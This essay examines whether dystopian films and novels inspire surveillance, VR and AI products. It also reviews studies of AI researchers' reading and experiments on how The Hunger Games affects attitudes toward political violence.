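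It is doubtful that the film was *necessary*. Michel credits the tiny camera chips in mobile phones and the graphics processors in games consoles with making the system possible, and Congress was ready to spend billions on anything that might stop the bombs. Somebody would probably have combined these technologies without the film. But Livermore had demonstrated Sonoma by 2004, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sonoma Persistent Surveillance System*, so there was already a system to fund when the money came. The film may have brought city-wide surveillance forward by a few years.

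The engineers' attitude is also evidence against Charles Stross's theory that technologists misunderstand the fiction they copy. Michel told Goldstein that everybody he interviewed who had worked on the technology knew it was dangerous, and that many raised the subject of privacy before he could ask. One source told him the engineers used to joke about building "Big Brother incarnate". They thought saving soldiers' lives mattered more and that rules could deal with the dangers. Michel added that the builders, nearly all men, had generally never been victims of unwarranted surveillance.

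### Minority Report: the screens and the police

Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002) is set in Washington in 2054, where the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Journalists credit the film with inspiring both predictive policing and gesture interfaces like the one its hero uses to sort through images on a glass screen by moving his gloved hands in the air.

John Underkoffler, the science adviser on *Minority Report*, designed the film's gesture interface. He had worked on similar ideas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 2006 he co-founded Oblong Industries to sell a working version. Research on such interfaces began well before the film, contrary to the usual story. In 1980, MIT researchers demonstrated Put-That-There, a system in which a user pointed at a wall-sized display and spoke commands. Underkoffler drew on laboratory research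 for the film and later turned it into a product, which resembles the film's interface because he designed both.

The film may still have affected the *design*, since Underkoffler had to work out a consistent set of gestures that an actor could perform and an audience could follow. It also gave Oblong advertising that no start-up could have afforded. The case for *necessity* is weak, because gesture research was already two decades old. Wanting the screens also does not mean endorsing anything the film condemns, since the police in Spielberg's film could do the same harm with a keyboard.

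Predictive policing is much closer to what the film warns against. In the film, three psychics foresee murders, whereas real systems mostly use records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, the best-known American product, grew out of work at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the mathematician George Mohler, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and their colleagues adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The model assigns each part of the city a background rate of burglary, and each new burglary raises the expected rate nearby by an amount that fades with time and distance. The software adds these together and marks the places with the highest totals for extra patrols.

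The design of PredPol, a predictive policing program, came from seismology rather than from *Minority Report*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess was already using statistics in 1928 to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend on parole, nearly thirty years before Philip K. Dick published the short story on which Spielberg based the film. PredPol's developers mentioned the film mainly to distinguish it from their product, which predicted where crimes would happen and not who would commit them. Police in Chicago later scored individuals on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. That is more like the film, but police departments had obvious reasons to want such a list regardless of the film.

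Wide-area cameras are another way to pursue the same goal. Michel describes efforts to write software that would flag cars whose drivers wander about or make sudden U-turns, because vehicles involved in violent assaults are often driven that way beforehand. He got lost on his way to visit a company that was developing the software, and his own aimless driving would have triggered it.

### Snow Crash and the metaverse

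Meta took the word "metaverse" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), but that doesn't show that it took anything else from the book. The novel's hero delivers pizza for the Mafia and lives in a storage unit, in an America that businesses have divided into private enclaves. He puts on goggles to enter the Metaverse, a shared virtual world where people appear as avatars and own property along an enormous street.

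The best testimony comes from Michael Abrash, a programmer who later became chief scientist of Oculus, the virtual reality company that Facebook bought in 2014. He wrote in a 2012 blog post that it had all started with *Snow Crash*, which convinced him in the 1990s that networked three-dimensional worlds were nearly possible and that he wanted to build them. He was neither promoting nor defending Meta's plans, since he wrote this before Facebook had any stake in virtual reality and nine years before the Torment Nexus joke.

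Abrash's account shows that a novel can lead an engineer to enter a field without determining what he builds there. Much of what Meta presented in 2021 predated *Snow Crash*. In 1986, Lucasfilm launched Habitat, an online world for home computers with avatars and virtual possessions. Stephenson has acknowledged that its makers used the word "avatar" before he did. Philip Rosedale, who founded the virtual world Second Life, has said that he was thinking about such worlds before he read the novel.

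Meta also had a strong commercial motive. In a 2015 internal email that later became public, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Facebook was vulnerable because it reached its users through phones that Apple and Google controlled, and that it should own the next platform. That reasoning doesn't depend on having read a novel. *Snow Crash* therefore probably fails on *necessity* as an explanation for the headsets and the billions of dollars spent, although the company would have needed another name without it.

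Stephenson does not seem to think that the Metaverse was the nightmare in his book. He said in 2021 that he had no connection with Facebook's plans, but he had spent several years as chief futurist at Magic Leap, a company that makes augmented reality headsets, and in 2022 he co-founded a company to support an open metaverse. His book satirises a society in which a man lives in a storage unit and his best home is a virtual one. Anyone who calls Meta's project a Torment Nexus has to say whether the book's nightmare is the virtual world or the living conditions outside it.

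### Her and OpenAI's voice assistant

*Her* (2013), by Spike Jonze, is hardly a dystopia. A lonely man in a clean and prosperous Los Angeles falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them, and then she leaves him. Some viewers see the film as a warning about dependence on machines, and others see it as a sad love story.

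On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that talked aloud, laughed and let people interrupt it. Many listeners thought its Sky voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted the word "her" that day. A week later Johansson said publicly that Altman had asked her to voice the system in September 2023, that she had refused, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky and said the voice was another actress's natural speaking voice.

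*The maker's word* is unusually good evidence here. Altman had named *Her* as a favourite AI film in September 2023 and praised its foresight about how people would talk to machines. His post on the day of the launch is weaker evidence because it was also an advertisement. His attempt to hire Johansson is stronger, since a company that only wanted a pleasant voice could have hired any of hundreds of actors.

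The timing is evidence against the accusation that OpenAI went looking for an imitator after Johansson refused. The company said it had chosen its voices by early summer 2023, and *The Washington Post* reported, from documents and recordings, that it had hired Sky's actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The casting call did not ask for someone who sounded like her. OpenAI could still have had the film in mind when it chose among the auditions, but the records do not show that it did.

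Engineering explains most of the design of OpenAI's voice mode. The earlier version passed speech through three separate models, one to transcribe it, one to write an answer and one to read the answer aloud. This took several seconds and lost the speaker's tone. The new model, GPT-4o, handled sound directly and replied in about a third of a second on average, which made it feel like a conversation. The flirtatious manner is harder to explain by engineering, and *Her* is a plausible influence on it. But voice assistants did not depend on the film, since Apple had released Siri two years before it came out. Spike Jonze, its director, said the idea for the film went back to a chatbot he had tried years earlier.

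### What a name can prove

OpenAI's critics could cite more than a resemblance, because Altman had spoken about the film and approached its star. Sometimes the main evidence is a name. English-language reports call China's national network of police cameras Skynet, which is also the name of the military AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. Fung and Etienne (2021) state in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics, that the Chinese system is named after the one in the films "without irony". They cite a newspaper article on the network's size but give no source for the name's origin.

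Other writers on the system disagree. According to the South China Morning Post's *“Skynet”, China’s massive video surveillance network*, "Skynet" is a literal translation of the Chinese name, Tianwang, which is part of an idiom meaning that justice is always done. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* calls the match with the films "likely unintentional". The Debrief's *600 Million Camera Skynet to Spy on Lunar Activity* reports that the Chinese government traces the name to an ancient proverb about a net in the sky that has a wide mesh but lets nothing through. The proverb derives from a line in the *Daodejing*, a Taoist classic more than two thousand years old.

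The proverb is enough to explain the name, since a police force would naturally choose a saying about criminals who cannot escape. The officials who chose it may also have known the films, because Chinese versions call the computer Tianwang too, and a government would have reason to deny naming its surveillance system after a murderous computer. But even if officials noticed the coincidence, nothing in the system's design came from the films, in which Skynet is frightening mainly because it controls weapons. The Chinese system grew out of Safe Cities, an urban video surveillance programme that began in 2003, two years before the Chinese Skynet.

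The confusion may come from a video wall at the Beijing headquarters of Megvii, a face recognition company. *The facial-industrial complex* (2017), a magazine report, describes the wall as named "Skynet" after the *Terminator* films. Megvii also supplies technology to the government's network, according to Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018). A visitor could easily think the company's joking reference to the films also applied to the government's cameras.

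Two other governments have used the name Skynet. Britain launched its first Skynet military communications satellite in 1969, fifteen years before the first *Terminator* film, so the film cannot have inspired the name. The NSA's SKYNET program searches phone records for patterns typical of terrorist couriers. Whoever named the program very likely knew the film, but its method is ordinary machine learning and was not taken from the film.

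Even founders who name a company after something in a story may take little else from it. Palantir, the American data analysis company, is named after the seeing stones in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, a fantasy rather than a dystopia. The stones let their users see distant places, but the villain Sauron uses one to corrupt a wizard and drive a ruler to despair. Peter Thiel and his co-founders adapted the company's central idea from software that PayPal had used to catch fraud. The name is good evidence that they had read Tolkien and liked the idea of seeing everything, but it doesn't show whether they overlooked what happens to the stones' users or thought they would handle the stones better.

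### How the cases came to attention

All these cases became famous because the resemblance was striking, so they are a poor guide to how often fiction leads to technology. Suppose critics together remember a thousand dystopian books and films, each with ten invented devices. If one device in five hundred happens to resemble something built later for unrelated reasons, the critics will find twenty remarkable matches without a single case of influence, and they will seldom write about the other 9,980 devices.

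A film can also influence a product when the resemblance looks like a coincidence or is no longer visible. Before Michel's book came out, people who worked with wide-area cameras often mentioned *Enemy of the State*, but only as a handy comparison, and a careful sceptic would have wrongly called the likeness a coincidence. Other engineers may have taken an idea from a film and changed it so much while developing a product that nobody has thought to ask them about it.

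A history that starts from finished products also leaves out projects that a warning prevented. Dade County, Florida, applied for a federal grant to study wide-area surveillance of part of Miami, but objections from elected officials ended the plan, according to Asia Times. If any of those officials had *Enemy of the State* in mind, the film helped to block a use of the technology it had helped to inspire.

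A fairer study would choose its cases before anyone knew whether a story had inspired them. Sonoma won an R&D 100 Award, which goes to about a hundred new technologies a year. A historian could take every winner from one year, search the teams' early proposals and notebooks for mentions of films or novels, and then interview the teams. The interviews should come last because an engineer asked whether a film inspired the work will probably be able to think of one.

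## What AI researchers and designers say they take from fiction

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard started from researchers instead of finished products. For *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study, they interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence about other scientists. They found six roles for literature, which Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, illustrates from the interviews:

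- *Research focus.* William Gibson's *Neuromancer* prompted a team working on network technology to think about "a cooler interface", though the team already had its research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said Agatha Christie's books had helped her understand how people behave.
- *Career choice.* Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine Susan Calvin is a robot psychologist, were a key reason why one interviewee went into cognitive robotics.
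- *Community.* A major British AI centre has communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took the names as a hint that she ought to read them.
- *Communication.* Researchers bring up *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* when they explain their work to the public, sometimes to show how little it resembles the story.
- *Ethics.* One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds. Another mentioned Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* as a help in becoming more ethically self-aware.
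- *Modelling of futures.* To picture societies that their research might lead to, interviewees turned to Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels and the Bloomsbury group, whose lives suggested what people might do without jobs.

*Neuromancer* is the clearest example of a dystopia that people found attractive. The network team liked how its technology looked, much as the engineers at Autodesk had. *The Terminator* was mostly a nuisance to researchers, who had to address it before they could describe their own work because the public already knew it. Examples of dystopias serving as warnings are harder to find. Dillon writes that fiction helps researchers think about the consequences of their work and where it should go, but she gives no example of anyone who changed course because of a dystopia.

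Some AI researchers may still have dropped a project because of a novel. If one in twenty had, a random sample of twenty researchers would include none of them about 36 per cent of the time. Interviews on this scale can show that fiction plays a particular role, but not how common that role is or that some other role is absent.

Dillon also says that direct influence is very rare and that stories about it are often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people commonly say. Clarke's fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at Lawrence Livermore trying unsuccessfully to design a space elevator.

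### Remembering why you became a scientist

A roboticist who read Asimov at twelve may later overstate his influence on her. She may also have had a good physics teacher and an uncle who repaired radios, but decades later Asimov is the best story to tell, especially in an interview about books. She may also have picked up the robot stories because she already liked robots.

A larger sample has the same problem. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022) reports a survey of 239 astronomers and space scientists at a British conference, of whom 93 per cent liked or loved science fiction and 69 per cent believed it had influenced their life or career choices. To learn whether science fiction leads people to become astronomers, a researcher would need to know how many children loved it just as much but chose other careers.

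People also choose which influences to mention in public. Amit Singhal, then or formerly a vice-president at Google, wrote "My dream Star Trek computer is becoming a reality" (quoted in Palgrave's *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*). That comparison makes the product look good, whereas an engineer has less to gain by crediting a frightening film. The influence of *Enemy of the State* on the Livermore engineer became public only years later. Public statements therefore probably understate how often dystopias give engineers ideas.

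Archival records can help with both problems. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the archive of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to study how his reading influenced his work. Letters written at the time aren't affected by how their writer later remembered events, but few researchers leave an archive as full as Simon's.

### What designers cite in their papers

Researchers also mention fiction unprompted in their publications. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 main papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), for six spellings of "science fiction". They found 175 references in 83 papers. In 31 of those papers the reference was trivial, such as a genre label in a film recommendation system. The team sorted the remaining 52 papers, fewer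 than 1% of those searched, by research theme. Only 21 of the 52 named a particular work or author.

| Theme | Papers | Example of a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Design research | 16 | Placing imagined products in the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* |
| Robots and AI | 10 | HAL, the computer in *2001*, disobeying its crew |
| New ways of interacting with computers | 9 | The "folding" of space in *Dune* |
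| Visions of computing and society | 9 | *The Truman Show* as a source of cultural bias |
| Changing or extending the body | 8 | *The Terminator* as a forerunner of implants |

The *Dune* paper, from 2008, is the best evidence that a story gave somebody an idea. It credits its technique to Frank Herbert's novel, in which travellers cross the galaxy by folding space. The software folds a large image so that a user can see distant parts of it together. This example passes the tests of *the maker's word* and *design*, but the team borrowed only a means of transport, which is not something the novel warns against.

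Other references contributed much less to the research. One team opened a paper on partly self-driving cars by saying that KITT, the talking car in the series *Knight Rider*, "is no longer science fiction". They could have written that sentence after finishing the research. Jordan and colleagues counted themes rather than purposes, so their figures do not show how many of the 52 papers took an idea from a story and how many used a story only as decoration.

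Dystopias also serve as warnings in these papers. A designer can imagine a new product in Orwell's world and ask what the Party would do with it, and the research that cited HAL was about conflict between people and artificial agents. These researchers used the frightening part of the story as a design tool, which is closer to reading it as a warning than anything in Dillon's examples.

Jordan and colleagues found that 37 of the 52 papers dated from 2010 or later, but they did not adjust for the number of papers the conference published each year. They also missed any paper that named *The Terminator* without using the words "science fiction", and they did not measure how well their coders agreed. They suspect that explicit references reflect only a fraction of science fiction's influence, and they planned to ask authors why they mention it or deliberately leave it out.

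### Stanley Kubrick's advisers

Some of the fiction that researchers cite came partly from other researchers. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) describes how Stanley Kubrick consulted Minsky and I. J. Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. Good was a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Kubrick believed what he heard, and said that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. HAL was therefore based partly on forecasts by people in the field, much as the screens in *Minority Report* came partly from laboratory research.

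Companies including Honeywell and Boeing contributed expertise and props to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in exchange for product placement. IBM withdrew its support when it heard that HAL would murder members of the crew. It evidently expected at least some viewers to take the murders as a comment on computers.

In 1951 Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about an imaginary country whose people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler said he was illustrating the misuse of an analogy. Heffernan thinks Turing took the satire literally and passed his mistake on to the field, and that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has since become a "holy grail" for researchers.

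For that last claim she cites a 2018 discussion of whether anyone could now build a computer to match HAL. This shows that people compare computers to HAL, but not that HAL influences which projects they choose. She also dismisses the fear because it comes from fiction. But Turing gave reasons for it that don't depend on Butler. He said thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

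Kubrick again consulted AI researchers for *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which Steven Spielberg completed after Kubrick's death and released in 2001. They included Hans Moravec, who had written about transferring human minds into robots, and Cynthia Breazeal, who builds sociable robots at MIT and credits the droids of *Star Wars* as an inspiration. In the film, a company sells a robot child who can love, while rising seas flood the coastal cities. Heffernan sees it as a fairy tale about an industry that cannot distinguish fiction from fact. Kubrick took advice from believers in intelligent machines for both films, so the advisers can hardly have determined how the films portrayed the technology.

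### Do films and research rise together?

In *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, the engineer Mateo Sanguino (2025) suggests that films create expectations about AI that help to bring about what people expect. Psychologists call this the "Pygmalion effect". He tried to measure the relationship between films and research by counting 415 films about AI in the Internet Movie Database and 484,537 research documents in Scopus, an academic index. From 1950 onwards, the yearly number of films statistically accounts for about 84 per cent of the variation in the yearly number of papers.

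Almost any two things that have grown since 1950, such as AI papers and airline passengers, would produce a similar figure. Between 2019 and 2024, however, the number of films fell from 28 a year to 15, while the number of papers rose from about 22,000 to 51,000. The geographic data don't support the theory either. North America was involved in 66 per cent of the films but 32 per cent of the papers, and Asia in 18 per cent of the films but 47 per cent of the papers. Mateo Sanguino found no significant relationship between countries' output of the two, although films are also watched outside the countries that make them.

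He also ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another. For example, an analyst predicts this year's papers from earlier years' papers, then checks whether adding earlier years' films improves the prediction. Using data from 2017 to 2024, he concluded that papers predict films two years later and that films predict laws on AI. He warned that these results do not prove causation.

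A more basic problem with his conclusions is that rerunning the test on the yearly counts he printed reproduces his results only with the directions reversed. The figures he gives for papers predicting films are those for films predicting papers, and his one-year result for films predicting laws is the one for laws predicting films.

Read correctly, the test addresses whether films drive research, but it offers almost no support for the idea. With a one-year delay, the number of films adds almost nothing to the forecast (p = 0.99, where a value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of an effect). With a two-year delay, he reports a p-value of almost zero, but it comes from a version of the test meant for large samples. The eight years of data leave only six usable years, from which the model has to estimate five numbers. The version for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.28.

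Even a long and reliable series of this kind would reveal little about dystopias, because it counts *WALL-E* and *The Terminator* as one film each, regardless of how they portray AI. In *Intelligence artificielle et science-fiction*, Michaud (2026) watched about forty films made since the 1960s and labelled their portrayals of technologies as favourable, hostile or ambivalent. *I, Robot*, for example, gets favourable labels for its household robots and a hostile one for the AI that turns them against people. Michaud describes the totals of 15 favourable, 19 hostile and 16 ambivalent labels as a nearly equal split, although he later concludes that most of the portrayals were negative.

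Michaud offers a theory of how frightening films could still encourage innovation. He proposes that some viewers remember mainly the harm and turn against the technology, while others remember the useful device and treat the disaster as an accident of the plot. He thinks the second group, whom he calls *fabulateurs innovateurs* (roughly, "innovating storytellers"), spread the desire to build the device. He did not survey any engineers or researchers, and he admits that he does not know how many people belong to each group.

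His table may contain an example of the second kind of viewing. He labels *Upgrade* (2018) as favourable because an implant restores and improves a disabled man's abilities, although the implant has taken over the man's mind by the end of the film.

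## Experiments on dystopian stories and political attitudes

People who love dystopian films may have held rebellious opinions before they saw any. Experimenters address this problem by randomly assigning people to watch a film or not, so any later difference between large groups probably comes from the film.

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), the American political scientists Jones and Paris tested how stories about totalitarian governments affect political attitudes, in three experiments with 973 people in all. They had started in 2014 with eight small focus groups of high school and college students, to hear what young people took from dystopian fiction. In Good Authority, a political science website, they recall students saying that the genre's "really rebellious feel" made them angry and ready for action, and that even ordinary people "can challenge the status quo".

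### The three experiments

The first experiment took place in April 2015 with 272 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. One group read about 1,700 words from the opening of *The Hunger Games*, Suzanne Collins's novel about a country whose rulers force children to fight to the death on television. They then watched 18 minutes of clips from the films, in which the heroine, Katniss, survives the arena and joins a rebellion. In the last clip, people she has inspired bomb a government dam. A second group read and watched about the same amount of *Divergent*, Veronica Roth's story of a city that sorts its people into factions. A third group answered the questions without reading or watching anything.

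For the main question, participants rated how far civil disobedience, damaging property, cyber-attacks, violent protest and armed rebellion are justified "if a government is perceived as unjust". They rated each action on a slider from "never justifiable" (0) to "always justifiable" (100). They also said whether they agreed that violence is sometimes necessary to obtain justice.

Both stories raised the scores for violence by about eight points. Using two stories makes it less likely that the result depended on something specific to *The Hunger Games*, such as its heroine or its fame. But both stories contain a lot of fighting, and the excitement of watching it might have made people more tolerant of violence in general.

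The second experiment tested that explanation on 408 students from 28 colleges. One group watched *The Hunger Games* again, one watched nothing, and one watched action scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films. The two sets of clips contained similar amounts of violence (just under six minutes and just under seven), and both groups of viewers reported feeling about equally excited. *The Hunger Games* again raised the scores for violence. *Fast and Furious* did not raise them significantly, so exciting violence alone is probably not enough to produce the effect.

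The comparison leaves other explanations open. The *Fast and Furious* group read nothing, watched for a third as long, and found their clips much less interesting. Comparison with a gripping nonpolitical story would have been a stricter test. Jones and Paris also describe the result by comparing each film group with the group that saw nothing. One film group can differ significantly from that group while another does not, even when the two film groups hardly differ from each other.

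In the third experiment, Jones and Paris tested whether any vivid account of people fighting their government would have the same effect as *The Hunger Games*. The participants were 293 students at one East Coast university, who took part in a laboratory for course credit. The comparison group read news reports and watched 17 minutes of footage about the 2013–2014 protests in Thailand, with tear gas, gunfire and crowds storming government buildings. The news did not raise the scores, and students who had seen *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violence than those who had seen the news.

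The table gives the average answers on the two most violent actions. Jones and Paris report them in their online appendix.

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: *The Hunger Games* / nothing | 20 / 12 | 22 / 13 |
| Experiment 1: *Divergent* / nothing | 18 / 12 | 24 / 13 |
| Experiment 2: *The Hunger Games* / nothing | 31 / 24 | 31 / 22 |
| Experiment 3: *The Hunger Games* / nothing | 30 / 25 (not significant) | 29 / 24 (not significant) |
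| Experiment 3: *The Hunger Games* / Thai news | 30 / 23 | 29 / 23 (not significant) |

The third experiment provides weaker evidence than a summary suggests, because *The Hunger Games* raised each score by only five points compared with students who had seen nothing, and that difference could be due to chance. The gap between fiction and news is larger partly because students who saw the news scored slightly lower than those who saw nothing.

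The Thai protests were also a poor match for Katniss's rebellion. One article the students read said that the Thai government "was democratically elected" and that its opposition was strongest among the urban elites and middle class. A student could accept everything in *The Hunger Games* about resisting tyrants and still think these protesters were in the wrong. The experiment makes it unlikely that footage of just any uprising would have the same effect as the story. It does not show that fiction persuades better than fact, because a documentary about an obvious tyrant might have worked just as well.

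### Distrust, apathy and the rebels' example

Critics of dystopian fiction often worry that it makes people cynical about politics or resigned to the worst. Jones and Paris looked for this and did not find it. Across the three experiments, trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 among people who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who had seen nothing. With samples of this size, a real fall of more than about three points is unlikely. *Hunger Games* viewers were also no less willing to sign petitions or contact their representatives. They felt no less able to influence politics in the third experiment, which measured this. The evidence on *Divergent* is weaker. Its viewers scored six points lower on intending to take part in politics. That difference was not statistically significant, but the group was too small to rule out a real drop.

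Collins hoped for something milder than armed rebellion. *Beyond Sensation*, an article on the trilogy, quotes her as wanting the books to "encourage debate and questions". The results also show a small effect in this direction. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* agreed three points more with statements such as "You can't have a democracy without political opposition".

The most natural interpretation is that viewers took the regime as the warning and the rebels as the model. Jones and Paris found that these viewers reported feeling both more upset and more inspired than those who watched the *Fast and Furious* or Thai clips. They imitated the rebels' way of acting, at least in the opinions they expressed. These viewers took a method from the story's heroes, which required them to accept its warning first, whereas an engineer who copies a dystopian device takes it from the villains.

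Katniss is a formidable fighter and becomes a leader, but watching her did not make people more likely to think that women are suited to leadership or combat. *The Hunger Games* also did not make civil disobedience seem more acceptable. People rated its acceptability in the seventies whether or not they had seen the clips.

The main question is also about a government assumed to be unjust, and participants must decide for themselves which governments are. In *Capital or the Capitol?*, Hill examines how left-wing and right-wing populists in the United States, who were bitterly opposed in 2016, converged in their responses to *The Hunger Games*. Both could see themselves as the rebels. A story may therefore make people more willing to justify violence against a tyrant without helping them identify one. Jones and Paris did not ask their participants whether they had a real government in mind.

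### How large the effect is

In *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, an essay reprinted in The Critical Flame, Jones and Paris write that dystopian fiction made people "8 percentage points more likely" to say that radical acts could be justifiable. That figure is the change in the average position of a slider, not the share of people who came to accept violence. Everyone may have moved the slider a little, or one person in ten may have moved it by 80 points and the rest not at all. These results would have very different implications for political violence, but the averages don't show which occurred. Even after the clips, the average score for armed rebellion was between 22 and 31, well towards the "never" end.

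Across all three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the scores for violent protest and armed rebellion by six and seven points. Standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary, allow comparison with other research. The sample sizes and significance levels in the appendix imply an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The average person who saw the clips would then score higher than about 60 per cent of those who saw nothing, compared with 50 per cent if the clips had no effect.

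That effect is close to the average for stories. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons on films, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants. On average, a story moved attitudes toward the view it favored by 0.28 standard deviations compared with no story or an unrelated one. Stories made purely to entertain changed attitudes as much as those made to teach something. Jones and Paris's experiments are included but make up only a small part of the collection. Their result is therefore believable, but it doesn't suggest that dystopias are unusually persuasive.

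The same collection suggests that effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more ordinary conditions, and the margin of error for the field figure included zero. The field experiments covered different topics, so the comparison is rough. If the effect Jones and Paris found shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from six or seven points to two or three.

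Participants in all three experiments answered the questions straight after the clips, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Rahmani and colleagues found effects weeks or months later in some studies, but in almost every study that measured people twice, the effect had faded. On the other hand, participants spent only half an hour with a story, while fans spend days with these books and films. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* scored about eight points higher on justifying violence, whichever group they were in. Fandom might have caused that, or younger people might be both keener on *The Hunger Games* and more tolerant of violence. The gap narrowed to six points once Jones and Paris allowed for age and sex.

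The collection also bears on their claim that fiction can be more powerful than news. In the few experiments that gave people the same information with and without a story, the story did better on average, but the difference was not significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. An experiment would not capture this advantage, because it makes everyone watch the news from Bangkok, which most people would not choose to watch at home.

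*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined 12 experimental comparisons and found a less favourable average effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, not clearly different from zero. Six of the 12 come from Jones and Paris, but two of those six tested the *Fast and Furious* and Thai clips, which were included for comparison and had little effect. The other six comparisons include slanted news stories and an ISIS propaganda video. The average is therefore weak evidence about dystopian fiction in particular.

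Their criticisms of method are more useful. Jones and Paris used a scale that nobody had validated as a measure of radicalisation, and Wolfowicz and colleagues found no sign that Jones and Paris had fixed their analysis plan in advance. That matters because they measured many outcomes, and some will differ between groups by chance. They also used one-sided tests for the questions about violence, which make it easier to find an increase and could not have detected a decrease. Two-sided tests would have been safer, since the conventional prediction was the opposite, that dystopias make people passive. Wolfowicz and colleagues also object that nobody measured opinions before the clips, but random assignment makes that largely unnecessary.

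Participants were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted. When Jones and Paris asked them what the study was for, only two of the 973 guessed a hypothesis correctly. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published a direct replication, although Jones and Paris have made their data public.

### Why few dystopias have led to violence

Saying that armed rebellion can be justified is a long way from taking part in one, and millions of people have watched *The Hunger Games* without bombing a dam. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, asks why only a handful of dystopias have moved people to political or terrorist acts. His answer is that it depends largely on what kind of struggle the story describes. He distinguishes five:

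- The dystopia is still preventable, and the reader is told so.
- The rebels can resist the regime and defeat it.
- They can resist but cannot win.
- They cannot save the society but can destroy it.
- They can do nothing at all.

*The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel that William Luther Pierce published in 1978, blames its readers for letting its dystopia happen and then gives them concrete steps for fighting it. Wolfowicz and colleagues list it among the books implicated in the radicalisation of several terrorists, in cases including the Oklahoma City bombing. Pierce wanted readers to imitate his rebels, so those who did had understood him correctly. Research limited to readers who missed an author's warning would leave out the most dangerous case, in which readers do what the author wanted.

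*The Hunger Games* also has rebels who win, but Berger thinks that stories like it are better at supplying slogans and images than instructions. Activists of many kinds have borrowed the Guy Fawkes mask from *V for Vendetta*. Jones and Paris cite a *New York Times* report from November 2014 about the detention of Thai protesters who had used the salute from *The Hunger Games*. It is odd that these protesters borrowed from an American story, given that news from Thailand had little effect on American students in the third experiment.

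*Nineteen Eighty-Four* belongs at the hopeless end of the list. The Party crushes every act of resistance, even private ones, and Berger argues that this leaves readers with a description of how such power works but little to imitate. Hopeless stories can still affect politics. Berger says that late nineteenth-century American novels depicting the country's collapse under Chinese immigration helped shape the debate over the Chinese Exclusion Act. He suggests that stories of total defeat frighten people into wanting society as a whole to act, usually through the law.

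Berger's scheme explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. He knew which books had been influential before he classified them, many books fit several categories, and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* shares its category with racist novels that had quite different consequences. Who reads a book probably matters at least as much as its plot. Pierce's novel appealed to people who already shared his hatreds, and only a few of them became killers.

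His argument suggests a limit to the experiments. Both stories that Jones and Paris used have successful rebels, and the *Divergent* clips end with the heroine stopping a mass killing. Their finding that dystopias do not cause apathy may hold only for stories like these. Someone who has just watched Winston Smith, the hero of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, learn to love Big Brother might well feel that resistance is useless. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same story with different endings, one in which the rebels win and one in which they lose.

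### Stories about surveillance

Few, if any, experiments have tested surveillance fiction in particular. The studies listed in the appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* include dramas about cancer, drinking, HIV, climate change and conspiracies, but none about surveillance. The search for those studies stopped at 2020 and excluded studies that used only written stories, so it may have missed some experiments on surveillance fiction.

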